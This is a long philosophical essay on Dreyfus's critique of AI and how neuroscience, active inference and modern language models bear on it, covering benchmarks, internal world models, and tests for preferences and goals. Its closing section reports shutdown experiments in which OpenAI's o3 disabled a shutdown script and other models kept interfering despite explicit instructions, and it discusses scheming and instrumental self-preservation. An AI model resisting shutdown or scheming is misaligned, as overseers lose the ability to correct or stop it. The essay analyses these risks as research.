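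Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that Pengi was a symbolic program. They thought its state for "the bee that is chasing me" was a symbol because it stands for something and affects what the program does. They said much the same about Brooks's robots. They were right on Newell and Simon's broad definition of a symbol, but that definition makes it hard to build any successful machine that isn't symbolic. Dreyfus had attacked programs that store context-free facts and search them for the relevant ones. Pengi does neither, so calling it symbolic doesn't defend the method he criticized.

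### Why Dreyfus was not satisfied

Agre and Chapman's work on Pengi grew partly out of discussion of a talk on *Being and Time* that Dreyfus gave at MIT in 1986. Dreyfus later conceded that Agre had understood readiness-to-hand better than he had. He had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, namely equipment, whereas Agre saw that an absorbed agent responds to a possibility for action and may not notice the thing that provides it.

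Dreyfus nevertheless concluded that both Brooks and Agre had avoided the relevance problem instead of solving it. Brooks's robots respond only to features that their sensors can detect and their wiring links to a response. Pengi has a fixed set of roles that things can play and a rule for responding to each. In both cases the designers had decided in advance everything that could matter, and the machine could not learn that anything else did. Herbert, for example, could not learn that a spilled drink on the desk mattered, even after causing many spills.

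The criticism is accurate, and Chapman made most of it first. He wrote that the best objections to Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognise some kinds of new situation. He thought a program that could acquire skills might meet all three objections. But the machines did establish a point Dreyfus needed, that organised, apparently purposeful behaviour can occur without a search through stored facts. Newell and Simon had once said that nobody could explain such behaviour without one.

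### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus found a more promising model in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits come to recognise smells, such as the smell of food. Freeman concentrated on the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose.

1. The rabbit is hungry. This arousal makes the neurons in its bulb more excitable and sets it sniffing.
2. A sniff carries odour molecules to receptors in the nose, which excite some of the neurons in the bulb.
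3. On earlier occasions, neurons that were active together when the smell led to food formed stronger connections. They now make up a *cell assembly*, so exciting a few of them excites the rest.
4. The assembly pushes the whole bulb into a characteristic pattern of activity. Freeman called such a pattern an *attractor*, because activity tends towards it from many starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the sides. The starting points that lead to one attractor are its *basin*.
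5. The bulb passes the pattern on to the rest of the brain, which prepares the rabbit to act. The details of which receptors were active disappear. When the rabbit breathes out, the pattern collapses, and the next sniff can produce another.
6. If a new smell turns out to matter, the bulb forms a new basin for it, and the patterns for familiar smells shift too.

Freeman's evidence came from a grid of about sixty electrodes on the surface of the bulb. Each sniff produced a burst of electrical waves with the same rhythm across the grid but different strengths at different electrodes. The map of these strengths differed between learned smells. The map for a smell also changed when Freeman altered what the smell led to, although the chemical was the same. After rabbits that knew the smell of sawdust learned the smell of banana, their map for sawdust also changed.

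Dreyfus drew much larger conclusions. He held that the rabbit's brain responds directly to the opportunity to eat, and that the pattern represents neither the carrot nor its smell. Since each experience rearranges all the patterns, he thought Freeman had found the physical basis of Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc. Past experience would already have shaped how the brain responds, so it wouldn't need to look up what is relevant. A teacher, for example, has learned to ignore the chalk dust in the corner of a classroom but opens a window when the room gets too warm. Dreyfus suggested that something outside her current task can draw her attention because other attractors continue to influence her brain, and that each shift of attention rebuilds the whole set of attractors.

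This last step doesn't come from the recordings. Freeman's rabbits learned a small number of smells, and Dreyfus wrote "presumably" when he extended the model from sniffs to human attention. He also admitted that a machine version would require a body and needs much like ours. The model explains how a familiar smell could affect a hungry rabbit at once, without a search, but not how a bettor who has never connected allergies with horse racing could see that the goldenrod matters.

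The claim that the pattern represents nothing is doubtful too. If someone puts the smell of carrot on a stone, the rabbit's bulb will presumably settle into the pattern that prepares it to eat, and that pattern will be wrong about what is there. Freeman's theory also included expectations, in which the brain prepares the senses for what an action will bring. Dreyfus dismissed this in a note as "bad phenomenology leading to dubious neuro-speculation" and proposed adding actor-critic learning, which his brother favoured. He therefore relied on Freeman's authority selectively, rejecting a part of the theory that sounded like belief.

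### What later neuroscience supports

The idea that experience changes how the olfactory bulb responds to a smell has held up well. In 2008 Wilder Doucette and Diego Restrepo recorded from neurons in the bulbs of mice that were learning which of two odours led to a reward. As the mice learned, some of the neurons changed their response to the same odour.

Freeman's claim that the information lies in the whole bulb, and not in small groups of cells, has held up less well. Each of his electrodes recorded the summed activity of many neurons, so the maps could not show what particular cells contributed. After Linda Buck and Richard Axel discovered the genes for odour receptors in 1991, researchers found that receptor cells of one type send their signals to the same few spots in the bulb, so the spots that respond depend heavily on the odour's chemistry. Freeman's claim that the bulb's activity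 is chaotic was also hard to test, because chaos is difficult to distinguish from noise in real recordings. By 2000 he was calling the activity "stochastic chaos".

Carl Schoonover, Axel and colleagues reported in 2021 that the response to an odour in the olfactory cortex of mice, the next stage after the bulb, gradually changes over weeks. After about a month, a program trained on the first day's recordings could barely identify the odours. This fits Freeman's statement that the brain has no fixed representations, but not his explanation, because the responses drifted without any new lesson about what the odours meant, and more slowly when the mice smelled the odours every day.

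Some of the clearest evidence for attractors comes from fruit flies. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain has one active region, which moves round the ring as the fly turns. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate another part of the ring, and the original active region died away and the new one persisted. Neuroscientists describe the active region as representing the direction the fly is facing. In darkness it gradually drifts out of line with the fly's true direction, so it can be incorrect. A brain can evidently work by settling into attractors and still represent things, so evidence for Freeman's dynamics does not support Dreyfus's conclusion.

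### Wheeler on relevance within and across contexts

The philosopher Michael Wheeler accepts most of Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI but thinks a Heideggerian science can include some representations. In *Cognition in Context* (2008), he adds that Dreyfus's phenomenology alone cannot replace the older approach, because scientists will not abandon even a troubled framework until they have another account of how a physical mechanism could produce intelligent behavior.

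Wheeler divides the relevance problem in two. One part is how an agent responds to what matters *within* a context, such as finding a mate or crossing a room. He tries to explain this with mechanisms that work only in the right setting. Barbara Webb built a robot to model how a female cricket finds a singing male. The cricket turns towards the side on which her eardrum vibrates more. The neurons that link each ear to her legs respond properly only to the rhythm of her own species' song, so other sounds do not steer her, and she does not have to identify a sound and then decide whether it is relevant.

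Webb's cricket needs no representations, but Wheeler's second example uses them. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that travels towards a light while avoiding obstacles, using an eye modelled on a fly's. As it moves, the robot makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles. It combines this map with the direction of the light to choose a heading, then makes a new map during the next movement. The map gives directions relative to the robot and does not record the obstacles' shapes or absolute positions. Wheeler calls such states *action-oriented representations*, because they describe the world only as far as the present action requires. The map works roughly like a belief, and the signal from the light roughly like a goal.

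Dreyfus had objected to an earlier version of Wheeler's view on the grounds that any system with representations must find the ones that matter now, so the old problem returns. Wheeler answers that the fly-eyed robot never has to choose among stored maps. Its body and wiring determine what the map is about, and the map does not describe the context. This reply succeeds, because Dreyfus's regress threatens a program that has to search a large store of facts for the relevant ones, and it doesn't follow that every inner state that can be incorrect causes the same trouble. Wheeler also argues that such representations fit Heidegger's account of practical problems, such as repairing a tool, but he agrees with Dreyfus that people don't experience smooth coping as involving representations.

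But Wheeler says that the cricket and the robot are as limited as Herbert. He therefore treats moving between contexts as a separate problem, since nobody can list in advance every situation a person may face. For this he suggests *continuous reciprocal causation*, Andy Clark's term for a system in which each part's behaviour depends on many other parts and keeps changing. He illustrates it with GasNets, small artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread and change how nearby neurons respond. Such a system can reorganise itself extensively. Wheeler thinks it would also be hard to describe in terms of representations, because no part keeps the same function for long.

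This is the weakest part of Wheeler's proposal. Researchers had evolved GasNets for simple tasks such as homing in on a target, and Wheeler concedes that the evidence is far from decisive. A system's ability to reorganise itself in many ways doesn't explain why it would do so in the way a new situation requires. Wheeler and Dreyfus largely agree here, since both regard the brain, as Freeman models it, as a system of this kind, and neither says how it would recognise that a weed matters to a race.

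### Desires as expected observations

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his colleagues developed *active inference*, a theory that tries to explain perception and action in the same way. On this theory, the brain has a model that predicts what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise the model or act to make the prediction come true. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match, so the prediction replaces both the goal and the command.

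For choices, the theory scores each possible course of action by its *expected free energy*, and the agent favours the course with the lowest score:

G(π) = −E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o | C)]

Here π is a course of action, s is the hidden state of the world and o is an observation. Q stands for the agent's estimated probabilities, and E for the average over everything the agent thinks might happen if it does π. The first term measures how much the agent expects to learn about the world. The second measures how well the expected observations match those it is set to expect, which the modeller writes as P(o | C), where C is the agent's preferences. A course of action scores well if the agent expects it to yield information, preferred observations or both.

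Suppose a rabbit thinks a carrot is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It can eat the grass in front of it or sniff the air, which would reveal where the carrot is. For illustration, its preferences assign a probability of 0.5 to the taste of carrot, 0.2 to the taste of grass, and 0.15 each to a scent from the left and a scent from the right. Sniffing gives the rabbit ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information, and eating grass gives it none.

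| Option | Information term | Preference term | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat grass | 0 | −ln 0.2 = 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Sniff | −0.69 | −ln 0.15 = 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Eat grass, after going off carrots | 0 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first the rabbit sniffs. If the values of carrot and grass are then swapped, the score for sniffing stays at 1.20, but the rabbit eats the grass instead, even though its beliefs about where the carrot is have not changed.

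Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in "Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology" (2022) that P(o | C) can be called a desire. They agree that the theory's account of motor control, such as raising an arm, needs no desires. But they say that models of decisions contain terms for what an agent wants and how strongly it wants it, even though these terms are written as probabilities. In their simulations, an agent leaves a dark room either to get something it prefers or to find out more, depending on these terms.

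Their argument is convincing for decision models. A hungry rabbit that finds no carrot revises its belief about where the carrot is, but it keeps "expecting" to taste carrot. By Michael Smith's test for direction of fit, a state that persists in this way and disposes the rabbit to change the world is a desire. In 2020 Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press had objected that a brain with only predictions could hardly distinguish what it believes from what it wants. Modellers avoid this difficulty by treating some predictions differently from the rest, which comes close to admitting that there are two kinds of state.

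Jelle Bruineberg and Erik Rietveld use Friston's ideas for almost the opposite purpose. In a 2014 paper they distinguish the *landscape* of affordances, everything the surroundings make possible for people with a certain way of life, from the *field*, the affordances that draw a particular person now. A skilled person is ready for several actions at once, and these states of readiness compete and combine until she moves towards a better grip on her situation. They take free energy to measure how poorly the person and her surroundings fit each other. They reject the view that the brain is like a scientist testing hypotheses about a hidden world, and they do not describe the skilled person as comparing outcomes with a stored list of preferences.

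They apply this account to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who received deep brain stimulation. Before treatment, a patient's field might contain little besides the urge to wash or check something, and afterwards many more things could draw the patient in. This description is illuminating, but a belief-desire theorist can say that the treatment changed what patients wanted. The electrodes are close to a region involved in reward, which fits the belief-desire explanation at least as well.

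The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Bruineberg and Rietveld apply only a minimal version of the theory to skilled responses, where Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer agree that desires may be unnecessary. The two sides disagree if choosing between a carrot and a patch of grass is also just responding to the stronger pull. The formula can't show whether it is. A programmer who simulates the rabbit stores its preferences separately, as the architectural reading requires. But a good fit between the formula and a real animal's choices would not show that its brain stores preferences separately, just as Savage's theorem does not show that people store utilities.

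Later work has brought active inference closer to ordinary decision theory. In 2023, Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues identified conditions under which an active inference agent takes the same actions as one that maximises reward. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley had shown in 2021 that the information term does not follow from extending free energy to future observations. The claim that agents seek information is therefore a further assumption, though a reasonable one.

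In 2022 Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke argued that the theory can also help with the relevance problem. Its models give each prediction error a weight, called its *precision*, according to how reliable the error seems in the circumstances. By learning these weights, an agent can learn to ignore some signals and respond strongly to others without examining them all. It could then learn that a shiny road matters more in winter than in summer, which Herbert and Pengi could not do. But an agent can only weight errors about things its model already includes. If a bettor's model doesn't include plants, it can't produce an error about goldenrod, and somebody has to add plants to the model until it can expand on its own to include what is relevant.

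## What learned systems show about the dispute

A network that learns from much of the text on the internet doesn't need anyone to add plants by hand. Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, the year researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But he had already made claims about neural networks that we can check against the systems of 2025 and 2026.

In his 2002 paper on the intentional arc, Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as a model of learning without rules. A trainer pairs inputs with the right outputs, and each example slightly changes the strength of the connections between simulated neurons. The network can then respond sensibly to a new input, although it has stored no rule and cannot retrieve any particular example.

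Dreyfus doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do. It may learn a similarity from our examples that we never noticed. When it surprises us, we can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was using a different standard all along. Dreyfus thought that people's bodies and satisfactions help determine what they treat as alike, so he expected a network with no front or back and no feelings about failure to miss the similarities we see and to look "hopelessly stupid" to us. Five years later he added that programmers would need a detailed model of a body with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and that they had no chance of building one.

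### Whether networks see the similarities that people see

Early image-recognition networks supported Dreyfus's view. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always said "cat", but the networks mostly said "elephant". They had learned to sort photographs by texture, which had worked well on ordinary pictures. In 2023, however, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a much larger network, which also had no body, went by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most earlier networks.

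Results for words are more favourable to Dreyfus. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for features such as how pleasant a thing is, less close for how it looks or smells, and least close for the movements it involves. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on visual features. A system without a body can therefore learn a great deal about how we group things, but its judgements are least like ours on the features that depend most on having a body.

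Dreyfus could also reply that these systems depend on human bodies indirectly, because they learned about chairs from sentences written by people who have knees and get tired. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the claim that the learner itself must have a body and needs like ours, since it requires only that the people who produced the examples had them.

The same is true of robots that learn by demonstration. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a system that controls a two-armed robot on wheels. It learned partly from about 400 hours of recordings of people operating such robots in around 100 homes. Nearly 98 per cent of the examples in its first stage of training came from elsewhere, including other robots and labelled pictures from the web. The robot could then put dishes in the sink or make a bed in homes it had never entered, though it sometimes could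 not open drawers with unfamiliar handles. More recently, the PYMNTS article *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96 per cent success, although a production line varies much less than a kitchen.

These robots have bodies that don't get hungry or hurt, so their success suggests that human demonstrations can supply much of what Dreyfus thought only human needs could. Their difficulties with handles suggest that they have learned less about how things work than a child who has opened a few hundred drawers.

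### Games without instructions

Borrowed examples help less when a task resembles nothing in them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games designed to be as unlike existing games as possible. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, and sometimes a cursor, but no instructions. She has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on ideas the designers assume everyone has, such as that objects persist and collide and that some of them pursue goals.

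The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes, compared with a typical person among those who completed it:

score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and in the official tests a run ends when the system has taken five times as many actions as the person. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, though many individuals failed.

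The best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Such systems could already write software, but their failure here looked like what Dreyfus had predicted. A simple program had done much better on an earlier preview of the test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley 2025) describes the program, which learns nothing and only keeps a map of the states it has visited and what it has tried in each. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, well ahead of language-model agents. Methodical trial and error can evidently get through many levels without much understanding, which is a good reason to count actions.

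Newer models did much better on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16 per cent for Opus 5 in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

The September figure comes from the standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to connect every model to the games. It lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With this harness, Astra scored as high as 99.9 per cent. At one setting, it also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

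Some of the improvement therefore comes from the harness, the software around the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent when the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher scores to keeping that reasoning and condensing the history. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with the previous model's 7.8 is 62.7, not 99.9. The gain from 7.8 to 62.7 is still very large.

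Dreyfus suggested in 2002 that the activity left in a network by earlier inputs might correspond to the perspective an expert brings to a situation. The harness results fit this idea surprisingly well, because a model that loses track of what led up to its present situation plays much worse. But the results are hard to reconcile with his view of the body, because Astra, which has no needs or limbs, played unfamiliar games with fewer wasted moves than most of the people who finished them.

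The games leave out much of what he thought difficult. Their rules never vary, and each has a fixed way to win. Everything that matters happens inside the grid, so nothing in them resembles the goldenrod by the racetrack. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

### What longer reasoning adds

Many recent models can write out reasoning before they act, and users can choose how much. Researchers can therefore vary deliberation while keeping the rest of the system the same, which is difficult with chess players. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings.

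| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost on standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

Reasoning appears to help a great deal on the standard harness, where the score more than triples between "low" and "max". But Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and the reasoning setting hardly mattered with OpenAI's features. The result for "none" is also hard to interpret. The model could still reason in its visible notes, and the run was the most expensive in the table, so its play was probably not effortless.

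The Dreyfuses say that experts deliberate when they meet something new, so even a clear gain from reasoning would not refute them. Astra's notes look like those of an expert in a new situation. It made up a compact algebra for the game and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which moves remained. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 also translated its tasks into algebra. Newell and Simon would have recognised these notes as symbols, but no programmer supplied them, and the network that produced them had learned its skills without explicit rules.

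Games that a system has practised are a better test of whether deliberation marks lesser skill. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured the playing strength of the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. Its network alone, which chose moves without looking ahead, had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten a professional two years earlier. With search, the same network had a rating of 5,185. At that difference, the network alone would be expected to win about five games in a million against the network with search. Looking ahead greatly improved the play of a system that was already excellent without it.

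Training can also replace search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that searches deeply. The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people online without searching through any continuations. It is much like the expert in the Dreyfuses' account, who no longer calculates what she once had to. But a network that doesn't search explicitly may still look ahead. The same year Erik Jenner and colleagues examined another chess network that chooses a move in a single pass. In difficult positions, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

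If a grandmaster's brain works at all like this, she could feel that she just sees the move even though her brain has already considered her opponent's reply. Machine search differs from human deliberation, so the comparison shows only that this is possible.

### Relevance without care

A transformer also avoids the regress that Dreyfus found in rules of relevance. For each word, it computes a list of numbers called a query, and for every word it can draw on, a key and a value. It compares the query with each key to get a score s, and converts the scores into weights:

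weight of word j = exp(sⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If the network is processing "goldenrod" in a race report and the scores are 3 for "allergic", 1 for "jockey" and 0 for "brown", the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Most of what the network carries forward about "goldenrod" therefore comes from "allergic". Real networks repeat this calculation many times in each of many layers. They need no further rule for choosing a rule of relevance, because training has already fixed how they compute queries and keys.

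The process can begin and still pick out the wrong facts. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one useful sentence in a longer text and asked models a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, a model could say who had been to Dresden only if it noticed that one character lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in that city. The experiment tests whether a machine notices such things about as often as people do, as McDermott's reply to Fodor requires. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 99.3 per cent of the time with short texts but only 69.7 per cent with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Later models may well do better.

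On one reading of this record, networks show that Dreyfus was right about rules but wrong about the body. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts the engineering success but argues from Heidegger's account of care that attention calculates what is relevant without anything mattering to the system.

1. Things matter to a person because her own life is an issue for her, and it will end.
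2. A model does not face death. When a training episode ends, the system resets.
3. So nothing is at stake for the model beyond the quantity that training makes it optimise.
4. It therefore has no standpoint from which to ask whether it should be optimising that quantity at all.

Shakeri's example is a medical triage program that succeeds at cutting costs by denying care to expensive patients. A person in its place might feel that something was badly wrong. He concedes that people and institutions often pursue a measure just as blindly, but says that they can at least feel uneasy about it.

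The fourth step is the weakest. A triage program may contain no information about hospitals except costs, but a language model asked to design such a program may well object. Shakeri can answer that the model objects only because its training rewarded such objections. But a doctor's scruples also come from her upbringing, and we still consider them hers. If unease need not show in anything a system says or does, the claim that machines lack it makes no prediction. Shakeri partly accepts this, since he offers his account as a diagnosis of what kind of thing a model is, not as a rival causal explanation of its errors.

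It is easier to test the claim that attention always treats things as detached objects, and Dreyfus's view that a learner's needs shape what it finds similar. Researchers could train two systems on the same examples but make only one of them vulnerable to the effects of its own choices. In 2022 Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried this on a small scale with networks whose ability to learn was affected by the pictures they classified. The vulnerable networks adapted better when the meaning of the labels kept changing, especially when it changed fastest. If larger systems showed the same effect, and robots with needs came to judge movements more as people do, Dreyfus's claim about the body would look much stronger. If systems without needs did just as well in every test, we would have little reason to think that care explains anything about intelligent behaviour, although Shakeri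 could still say that nothing matters to such systems.

### Internal models as beliefs

These systems might have beliefs even if nothing matters to them. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for finding beliefs inside a language model. A candidate internal state should be accurate, cohere with other such states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does.

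The best-known evidence comes from a network that learned the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move using only lists of moves, and only about 0.01 per cent of its predictions were illegal. They then trained a small second network, called a probe, to work out the position of the pieces from the first network's activity. The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to suit that position. The network's internal state represents the board, can misrepresent it, and guides what the network does.

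Dreyfus and Dreyfus began their essay on modelling the brain with a remark by two network researchers that information is better thought of as "evoked" than "found". The Othello result counts against taking this too literally, because the experimenters could find the information in the network and change it. But a 2023 follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues fits the Dreyfuses' view better. It showed that the network's activity encoded each piece most simply as "mine" or "yours", relative to whoever was about to move, rather than as black or white. This closely resembles Agre's deictic representation, and it is a problem for Shakeri's view that these networks deal only with detached objects.

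Other systems have much less orderly models. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through New York, and the networks gave nearly perfect directions. But the street map the team reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. After a few forced detours, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds. Its state met the standard of accuracy on familiar routes but not the standard of coherence. We would likewise hesitate to say that a driver knows the city if she knows one route by heart but gets lost at the first diversion.

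Jonathan Richens and colleagues argued in 2025 that flexible agents in general must have a model of their surroundings. They proved that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, each requiring several steps, then its choices contain enough information to recover how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. We can let the agent choose between two goals, one where an outcome happens at most a certain number of times in a hundred tries and one where it happens more often than that. We then vary the number and estimate the outcome's probability from the point where the agent switches goals. This is close to Savage's method of finding a probability by offering bets on coloured balls.

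The theorem counts against the idea that a machine could be as flexible as a person while relying on responses alone. But it applies only to agents that can observe their whole environment, and it doesn't cover agents that look only one step ahead. Because it recovers the agent's model of its environment from the agent's choices, it also supports the interpretive reading of the belief-desire model much more directly than the architectural one.

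### Testing for preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have preferences in a 2025 paper called *Utility Engineering*. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kitchen appliance to saving lives, and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred. Then they looked for utilities that would fit the answers. In their scheme each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

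P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is on average one unit better than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this scheme better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested formed a cycle, in which the model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. When answering open questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

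Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied the same year that such findings depend heavily on how the questions are asked. They found that models' stated preferences shifted with small changes in format, and that the ranking of lives was due in large part to forcing the model to choose. Mazeika's team asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent, even though it may have no view about the outcomes.

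The criticism weakens the particular rankings more than the general trend, since random answers would not become more consistent as models grew. But consistency about hypothetical outcomes is weak evidence of desire, because a desire disposes an agent to bring something about. A model trained on many people's opinions might give consistent answers without being disposed to do anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 attributing beliefs and desires to the character a model is playing, not to the network. If the answers change whenever the character does, their suggestion seems right.

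### Testing for goals

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness in 2024 that turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it pursues a given goal than if we assume it chooses at random. If there are two options and only one serves the goal, a system that always chooses that option scores 1 bit, one that chooses it 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53, and one that chooses it half the time scores 0.

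In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate a model's goal-directedness from its ability. They asked language models to build a tall tower from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. They tested the necessary skills separately and used the results to predict how tall a tower each model would build if it used those skills fully. If random choices would give a height of 10 and full use of its skills would give 30, a model that reaches 24 scores (24 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.7. Most of the models fell short of full use, for instance by taking too few measurements, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only modestly.

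Neither measure can distinguish a goal from a habit while conditions stay the same. A rat that presses a lever out of habit scores perfectly until someone spoils the food. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a clear case in 2022, using a video game in which the character earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the far right. Its earlier behaviour fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well.

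Some robots fail as Christopher Adams's heavily trained rats did. In 2025 Xueyang Zhou and colleagues tested systems that learn from demonstrations and succeed at more than 90 per cent of a standard set of tasks. The systems kept reaching and grasping when the experimenters replaced the target with something irrelevant or the instruction with gibberish. The original instructions seemed to state a goal, but they had little influence on what the robots did. Language models, by contrast, usually change what they do as soon as a prompt gives them a new goal.

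Researchers can also look for goals inside a network. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse to cheese in a maze. They found eleven parts of it that tracked the cheese's location, and editing those parts often sent the mouse somewhere else. Since the maze walls stayed the same, this is some evidence for the architectural reading. However, the goal was spread across many parts of the network, and the mouse sometimes headed for a corner where cheese used to be.

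In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by a model-free method. They found internal states that encoded where the network would later push the boxes, and when they changed those states, its route changed too. Model-free training had produced a system that plans, so even if human skills come from model-free learning, as Stuart Dreyfus thought, it doesn't follow that skilled people act without a model.

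### Which arguments about risk need inner goals

These distinctions matter for arguments that AI could be dangerous, because those arguments depend on different assumptions about a system. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable system reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, because both help it achieve the goal. His argument applies only if the system has a goal that continues to guide it in new situations and a model of what will serve that goal. The robots that grasp whatever is in front of them don't meet this condition. But the goal doesn't have to be a separate stored item, and nothing has to matter to the system in Heidegger's sense.

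Showing that a model is scheming, in the sense Joe Carlsmith analysed in 2023, takes more than a consistent set of answers about kitchen appliances. A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. It must have aims that outlast the present task, understand that it is in training, and choose its behaviour for that reason. Good behaviour during tests is no evidence against scheming, so evidence from inside the model, of the kind Mini and Bush collected, would be especially valuable.

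Many other risks depend only on what a system reliably does. A triage program that denies care will harm patients whether or not it wants to save money. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software needs it to follow instructions but doesn't need it to have aims of its own. The interpretive reading is enough for these risks, and sometimes a description of the system's habits is enough.

Shutdown experiments in 2025 illustrate the difference. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities, gave models a series of sums and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model often disabled the shutdown script. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the model plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the sums, and it always complied. This suggests that o3 had been trying to finish its task and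 had no settled aim of staying on. Palisade later found that some other models continued to interfere despite explicit instructions. It is still unclear what goal those models were pursuing, but their interference is a problem for anyone who needs to be able to switch them off, whatever the goal.
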